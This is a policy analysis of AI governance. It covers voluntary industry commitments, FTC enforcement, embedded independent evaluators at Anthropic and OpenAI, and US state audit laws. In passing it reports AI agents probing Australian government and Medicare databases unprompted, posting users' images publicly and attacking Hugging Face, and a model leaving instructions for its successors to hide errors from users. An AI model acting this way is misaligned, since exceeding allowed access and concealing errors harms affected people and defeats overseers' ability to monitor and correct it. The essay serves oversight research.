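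The best record of what the earlier promises produced is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

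A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of security, not that the company had none. A developer has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* mentions an earlier assessment by MIT Technology Review, which found some progress on cybersecurity and red-teaming but more work to do on public reporting. The two assessments are compatible if companies improved their security without publishing much about it. But anyone checking whether a particular company had kept its promise to protect its weights would usually have found no public evidence.

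Even a high score cannot show that the commitments changed anything. FedScoop points out that the companies might have done the same work without a pledge, and many had commercial reasons to test and secure their models. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. The accord does not require this of its signatories, although the study covered five of them.

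Whether companies keep promises made to one president also depends on who holds the office next. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not mean that they abandoned their commitments. A statute would have bound the companies regardless of their answers.

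### What self-regulation did in other industries

Other industries have much longer records of self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged public trust in the chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. Like the accord, it relied on companies to keep their promises, and it had no explicit penalties for those that did not.

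Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effects in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to track members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for how harmful each chemical was. They found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster, and if anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join, as one would expect if some joined mainly to improve their reputation.

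Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not measure. The slower improvement is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to deliver its promised benefits than that it did harm. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

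A more useful question for improving the accord is when companies do keep such promises. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied this in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had formally committed to finding and reporting their own violations, under a federal policy that offered lower penalties in return. Short and Toffel examined which of them then complied better with the law.

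Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst for those that most needed to change.

The finding about threats can be reconciled with the enforcement pyramid, because Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted officials to persuade while keeping severe penalties in the background. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a government should inspect often and avoid extracting promises by threatening the company. The accord came about under nearly the opposite conditions. No agency inspects the signatories for compliance, and the administration had used a severe penalty against one of them three months before the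 accord.

Factories are an imperfect comparison because inspectors can measure their emissions. Nobody yet has a comparable measure of how safely a company develops AI, so researchers would struggle to repeat either study on the accord's signatories. A regulator's own observations therefore matter more, since the published numbers cannot replace them.

### The Federal Trade Commission as a backstop

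The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish some broken promises under the federal law against deceptive business practices. It must show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it mattered to their decisions. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that by making their commitments public, the signatories have given the FTC a way to act against any company that breaks them.

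FTC enforcement could work for precise claims. Suppose a company told customers that an independent auditor had examined its controls, when the auditor had read only a summary written by the company. The FTC could compare the claim with the auditor's records. The accord would help show that the claim mattered, since it describes the audits as a way to give customers and the public confidence. A case about whether the controls were "robust" would be far harder to win, so the vague wording that critics dislike also weakens this backstop. The dates agreed in December strengthen the backstop a little.

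For a first deception, the FTC generally obtains an order forbidding the company to repeat it, and can seek a fine only if the company breaks the order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The delay changes the outcome of the earlier invented example of a partly captured overseer, in which the company kept the safeguard because the overseer held a fine in reserve. If the overseer can impose the fine only after a first order, the company's expected loss from the first breach falls from 207.5 to 57.5, less than the 100 it saves by cutting the safeguard. The company would then cut the safeguard and restore it when ordered to. This may be tolerable for a misleading privacy notice, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that could do serious damage before the overseer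 issues an order.

The FTC can also act only against companies that have said something misleading. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, so the FTC cannot act against Microsoft or Amazon for breaking it.

### The FTC's investigation

The day after the signing, the FTC disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central reports that the investigation had been under way for weeks and concerned how companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about the resulting incidents. It also reports that the FTC planned to demand documents and compel testimony from executives. Unlike CAISI, which depends on what companies agree to supply, the FTC can legally compel them to provide information.

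The FTC also reportedly wanted evidence from METR, the non-profit evaluator, which had examined several of the incidents. METR's records might show whether the companies' public accounts matched what an outsider saw. But a developer that expects an evaluator's notes to reach an enforcer has a reason to show the evaluator less, as with the Commons committee's plan for Britain. If the FTC took only the records that bear on a specific public claim, the rest of the evaluator's work could stay confidential.

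The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' campaign for safety rules as an attempt to build a moat, a barrier that keeps competitors out because only large firms can afford to comply. This is Stigler's argument, and Ferguson's scepticism makes him unlikely to favour the largest developers. He could still enforce the accord, since the FTC can punish a deceptive promise even if he doesn't think the promise was a good idea.

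Ferguson's other post is a greater concern. Trump also made him one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps run the government's effort to keep American AI ahead while his agency investigates the companies that are supposed to achieve this. British and European officials have a similar conflict, but it is mostly between parts of one institution rather than between two jobs held by one person. No public evidence shows that Ferguson has favoured the companies.

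### What OpenAI told Australia

OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia shows how little the accord would help outsiders who need to know about a company's failure. AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases, including those of Australia's national healthcare system, without being told to. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about the agents' access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

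A company may reasonably delay a warning for some time, because it has to find out what an agent did and an early warning based on incomplete logs may be wrong. But the body whose system is affected needs the warning most in those first days, when it can still close the weakness and check whether anyone's records are at risk. The company responsible bears most of the embarrassment if it reports early and little of the harm if it waits.

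The four layers would not have changed this. They call for a company to detect unintended access, fix the cause and tell its board committee. OpenAI could have complied with the accord without telling Australia anything. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the authorities.

Voluntary disclosure is also limited to what the company knows. According to AI Central, OpenAI's agents had separately posted users' images to public websites without the company noticing. Better internal controls might have caught this, so the accord could help with detection, though it does little for disclosure. A duty to tell the affected party within a fixed number of days would easily fit on the same page, and an auditor could check compliance by comparing the company's logs with the dates of its warnings.

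### Flexible standards or rules written by incumbents

The Cato Institute makes the fullest case for the accord. It argues that detailed rules can quickly become obsolete as models change, while a company can revise its controls as soon as it learns something new. Companies may choose their own auditors, so the government does not need a licensing body to decide who may audit. Such a body could be slow, and it could be captured, for instance by established auditors who wanted to keep new ones out. Cato also expects audits to help the courts if a model causes harm, because a judge could use the audit record to distinguish a reckless company from one that followed the best practice of the time.

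The argument about flexibility is strong, but it supports broad standards better than voluntary ones. A law could require a competent, independent audit and leave the methods open. The argument about licensing is weaker because, without a licensing body, an auditor who wants work has to please the companies, and a company that dislikes one auditor's report can hire another. Removing the licensing body therefore moves the risk of capture from an official to the auditor. The evidence that Cato expects to help judges would also be much less useful if auditors competed by being lenient.

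Cato itself objects that a new developer that had not signed could ignore the accord, and that smaller firms had no say in standards that courts might later treat as normal practice for everyone. It also objects that the accord does not explain what the government may do to a company that falls short. Cato asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether officials might again use export controls, as they did with Fable 5. Signatories thus have a weak duty and face an uncertain penalty, so the accord is a poor deterrent.

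AI Central's criticism concerns legislation that could follow the accord, which says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress copied the four layers into a statute, the six signatories would have drafted the rules and begun to comply before their rivals knew the terms. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to set up the teams, audits and committees from scratch.

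How much this would hurt them depends on whom the law covered. An audit is a small expense for a company that spends billions on training, and a law limited to such companies would shut few competitors out of the market. The same duties could be ruinous for a university laboratory or a company with twenty staff. But the signatories might do more harm by keeping the standard low. A statute that required only that controls be "robust" and work as the company intended would be cheap for everyone and would let the largest developers say they complied with federal safety law. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of influence corrosive capture.

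The accord is poor evidence that such capture has already happened. Carpenter and Moss's test requires the industry to have sought the weaker policy, but AI Central itself reports that the companies were calling for binding federal oversight in September and signed an accord weaker than any of them had publicly demanded. The administration openly preferred not to regulate, so the weak text may reflect its wishes more than the companies'. But companies can call for strict rules in public while expecting not to get them, and no record of the drafting has been published to show who asked for what.

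Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for outside evaluators to be embedded in the companies to watch the work continuously. The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not specify how much access that person would have. An embedded evaluator would satisfy it, but so would an auditor who visited once a year.

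## Independent evaluators embedded in AI companies

Embedded evaluators would have much closer access than the accord requires for outside auditors. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day. By late November, both companies had reached agreements with evaluators. No law required these agreements, so the companies chose whom to admit and negotiated what the evaluators could see and publish.

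### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside testers usually receive a model when it is nearly ready for release. They see how it behaves on the tasks they set, but not what happened in training or how it behaves when the developer's own staff use it. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. A tester with only the released model might have noticed some concealment but could hardly have traced it to its source. Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so records of their ordinary work can reveal behavior that tests miss.

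Embedded evaluators can watch the company as well as the model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys a model, talk directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows the value of such access. The evidence of what OpenAI's agents had done was in the company's internal records, and outsiders could not have reconstructed it by testing a released model. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine those records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, credits the outside investigators with revealing the scale of the incident.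 But they arrived after the attack, and only because OpenAI agreed. Evaluators already embedded at OpenAI could have started sooner and would have known more about how the agents normally behaved.

METR's access to developers has grown over several years. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and said it had no formal access commitments. By early 2026, several developers were showing METR their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed each company's overall risk, not just a single release, but the companies had to approve any non-public information it disclosed.

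Evaluators' right to publish has grown more slowly. In a summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for flaws in its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the two organisations could not independently disclose any redactions.

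### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to anonymous sources cited in The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

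Anthropic announced its agreement with METR ten days later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will therefore see much of this material and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic excludes architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says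 it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. The six also may not share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. This right matters because readers can't judge a redaction without help from someone who has seen the original.

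Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. Starting cautiously with an unfamiliar organisation is reasonable, but Anthropic decides when to move it to a higher tier, so an evaluator hoping for more access has a reason to avoid early conflict with the company.

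### Accenture as a paid evaluator

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, in September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A critical report could therefore endanger both a large contract and a commercial partnership.

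In October Anthropic listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, and said they should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation unit may depend heavily on Anthropic. Accenture also brings knowledge of how businesses use AI, and more staff than any non-profit could offer. The arrangement is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

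### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quote the announcement at length. Each organisation has a separate subject:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
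- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

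METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Goodfire's role is the least like an overseer's. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which at least suggests it values its independence.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, so its agreement is the best one to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

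| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models subvert human control, for agreed models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Only approved employees, though Apollo can suggest others |
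| Information kept back | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
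| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The limit on publishing what employees say could matter most. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety test went wrong, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that it declined. The rule protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, but Apollo may have to show OpenAI what an employee said before publishing it, and in a small team the company might guess who said it.

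Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

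OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz accepts that this is plausible but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, which the announcement did not mention. He is right that the programme falls short of the pledge, since evaluators who can speak only to approved staff about a few agreed subjects have less access than employees normally do. But this is a first phase, and a short pilot with published limits is easier to improve than a broad, untested promise.

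### A critical report with much of its evidence missing

METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, described this work as separate from the new embedded programme, but METR had similar rights to disclose redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and around fifteen interviews.

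METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. It also found that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

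METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially harmful and might help other developers go faster.

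That is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a government body that can protect secrets. Readers know that METR disagrees with Anthropic about the August report but cannot check most of the evidence. They must trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Some signatories work at METR, SecureBio or Transluce, so the letter partly expresses what evaluators want from their own contracts. It sets five conditions:

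1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and meaningful independence, with no other significant business with AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redactions should be limited in time and purpose.
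4. Companies should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions on access and publication. But its exclusion of model architecture goes beyond the Forum's exceptions, which protect other people's data, not the company's own designs. Accenture fails the first condition because it does other business with Anthropic, even if its fee does not depend on what it finds.

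OpenAI does better on the second condition because its first phase includes four organisations, but their subjects barely overlap, so they may have few chances to disagree. It falls well short of the fifth condition because of its limits on conversations and internal messages. METR's funding from donors helps with the fourth condition at both companies, since neither can stop METR's income by ending an agreement, though either can still end its access.

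The letter also calls for rules like these to be standardised and enforced. No law currently requires companies to meet the conditions. The letter presents embedded evaluation as an addition to wider outside scrutiny.

### Does METR have enough independence and staff?

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they sell model use. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

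SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

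The essay also questions METR's funding. Free tokens are worth money, and Gyges finds further links through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected METR to receive the money but concedes that this is unproven.

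METR has responded to such criticism by saying that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers the charge of direct payment but doesn't address the tokens, the social ties or the donors who have invested in Anthropic. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, although disclosure doesn't remove them.

METR's November report is stronger evidence of its independence. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to say publicly that the company's risk report understated the truth, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to investors. The finding was not all bad for Anthropic, since investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. But METR's criticism of the August report and its public complaint about redactions are difficult to explain as favours.

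Gyges's objection about numbers is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly predicts in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Resident bank examiners have the same difficulty, even though their teams are about three times as large. A team of six already takes about a sixth of METR's staff, and similar teams at five developers would take 30 of the 35.

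To protect trade secrets, the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at the same time. This could worsen the shortage, and it would prevent the same person from comparing developers, as bank examiners compare banks in a horizontal review. But relying heavily on one organisation is also risky. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the oversight of both. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who welcomed embedded evaluators, warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

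Gyges wrote the essay a month before Anthropic announced METR's publication rights, which weaken the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw access. Ending the agreement after a critical report would be embarrassing, but a company could let it lapse quietly or offer less access at the next renewal.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a great deal from employees, who know which documents to ask for. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

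Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR had been his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that remaining employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

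OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their public letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

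The public evidence does not show who is right. An employer may have to keep personnel matters private, and employees who work with evaluators can still mishandle secrets. Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR has not come true, since OpenAI signed its agreements the next month, including one with METR. But a colleague who does not know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little.

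A list of employees approved to speak with evaluators could help if it assures those on it that they may speak freely, but it could also leave out the person who knows about a problem. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews. These would protect employees better if the contract also barred the company from punishing anyone for what they said in good faith.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

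The best experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as Anthropic does with Accenture. Auditors who reported high readings risked losing the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Over two years they studied 473 factories, randomly assigning about half to the new system while the rest continued to hire their own auditors.

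Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so a factory could not choose a lenient auditor or withhold payment from a strict one. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. For airborne particles, they reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit, while the repeat measurements found that about 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some of them also audited factories under the old system, where they continued to report falsely. Much of the difference is therefore due to the incentives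 rather than the auditors' characters.

Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. The heaviest polluters made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator concentrated its penalties on extreme violations.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Its auditors also measured physical emissions, which someone else could measure again, while an evaluator's judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer is harder to check. Still, auditors and evaluators have the same conflict of interest when the company they assess chooses and pays them.

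| Feature in Gujarat | METR | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No, each developer agrees to admit it | No, Anthropic chose it |
| Payment from a central pool | Partly, because donors pay, but companies supply tokens | No, Anthropic pays |
| Repeat checks of a random sample | No | No |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | No |

Some of the missing features would not be difficult to add. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigned evaluators from a list of qualified organisations. Each company could object to an evaluator because of a real conflict of interest, but not because of a reputation for strictness. With so few developers and evaluators, rotation might work better than a lottery. A second organisation could also repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same model version. The developer would need to give it access to that version, but this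 would be easier to arrange than a second full assessment.

### Findings without legal powers

Honest auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could act on what they found. An embedded evaluator can publish a warning, subject to redactions, but cannot demand a withheld document, fine the company or delay a release. Anthropic had no legal duty to act on METR's finding that the company may have crossed its early warning threshold.

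The earlier invented figures help to show the difference. A developer saves $100 million by cutting a safeguard and loses $50 million in reputation if the public finds out. Even if evaluators detected and published every breach, the developer would still gain by cutting it. Suppose that they detect only half the breaches, but that a regulator reads their reports and imposes a $600 million fine in half of those cases. The developer's expected loss is then

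0.5 × (50 + 0.5 × 600) = 175

in millions of dollars, which is more than it saves. The evaluators supply the knowledge that makes the fine possible, and the regulator supplies the reason to take their findings seriously.

Governments already have some uses for such findings. The EU's AI Office could compare them with developers' answers to its questions about outside evaluation. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to produce records that evaluators can't demand, but a report from someone who has worked inside the company may help the government's lawyers decide which records to request.

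Companies may show less to evaluators who help an enforcer, a risk also raised by the FTC's interest in METR's records. But if evaluators promised never to help one, they would be most useful to a company when it had the most to hide. A contract could keep ordinary working notes confidential while letting evaluators report serious dangers and broken public commitments directly to a regulator, without redactions. The regulator would then see the evidence that readers of METR's November report could not.

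## Audit laws in the US states and Congress, and who shaped them

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Anthropic and OpenAI hosted embedded evaluators voluntarily, but a developer that skips the Illinois audit will face a fine. California has passed two laws about who may carry out such audits, and two members of Congress have drafted a federal version. Much of this legislation builds on what the companies were already doing, which raises the question of how much of it they wrote.

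### How company policies became law

At the 2024 Seoul summit, developers promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. California made this a legal duty the next year with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for catastrophic risks. Illinois largely copied that law in 2026. In both states, a framework must explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so the companies' shared practices help define what the state enforces.

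Audit requirements were harder to enact. An early version of SB 53 would have required an annual independent audit, but the final law did not. Legislators also dropped audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any such requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee quotes four trade associations that called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no agreed procedures or professional rules.

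They had a point, but few firms will train auditors until companies have to buy audits. To address this, Illinois required audits and California wrote rules for auditors.

### Illinois requires an audit but approves no auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The Act's audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

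The developer chooses and pays its auditor, who must have relevant expertise, although no official checks this in advance. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules prevent a developer from directly paying for a favourable report, but it can still give next year's contract to a more lenient auditor, as factories in Gujarat could before the experiment there.

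The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on frameworks, including the rule that it must follow its own framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. It can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, the state would ratify each company's rules first, but Illinois does not require this.

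Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, although the developer may forbid them to copy it or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but must describe in general terms what it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general get a redacted copy too. If as much evidence were redacted from an audit report as from METR's November report on Anthropic, Illinois officials would know little more than the public.

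The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros. In the earlier hypothetical example of a partly captured overseer, if the fine were $1 million instead of $600 million, the developer's expected loss would be $57.75 million, well below the $100 million it saves by cutting the safeguard.

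Other parts of the Act may be more useful. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which most oversight has missed. The Act also protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But it defines such incidents narrowly, mostly as events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify.

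### California approves auditors but requires no audit

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency can suspend an auditor that has a conflict of interest or misrepresents its findings. The company being assessed may pay the auditor "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result.

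Each approved organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require these organisations to report on the companies they assess, and it explicitly allows developers not to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

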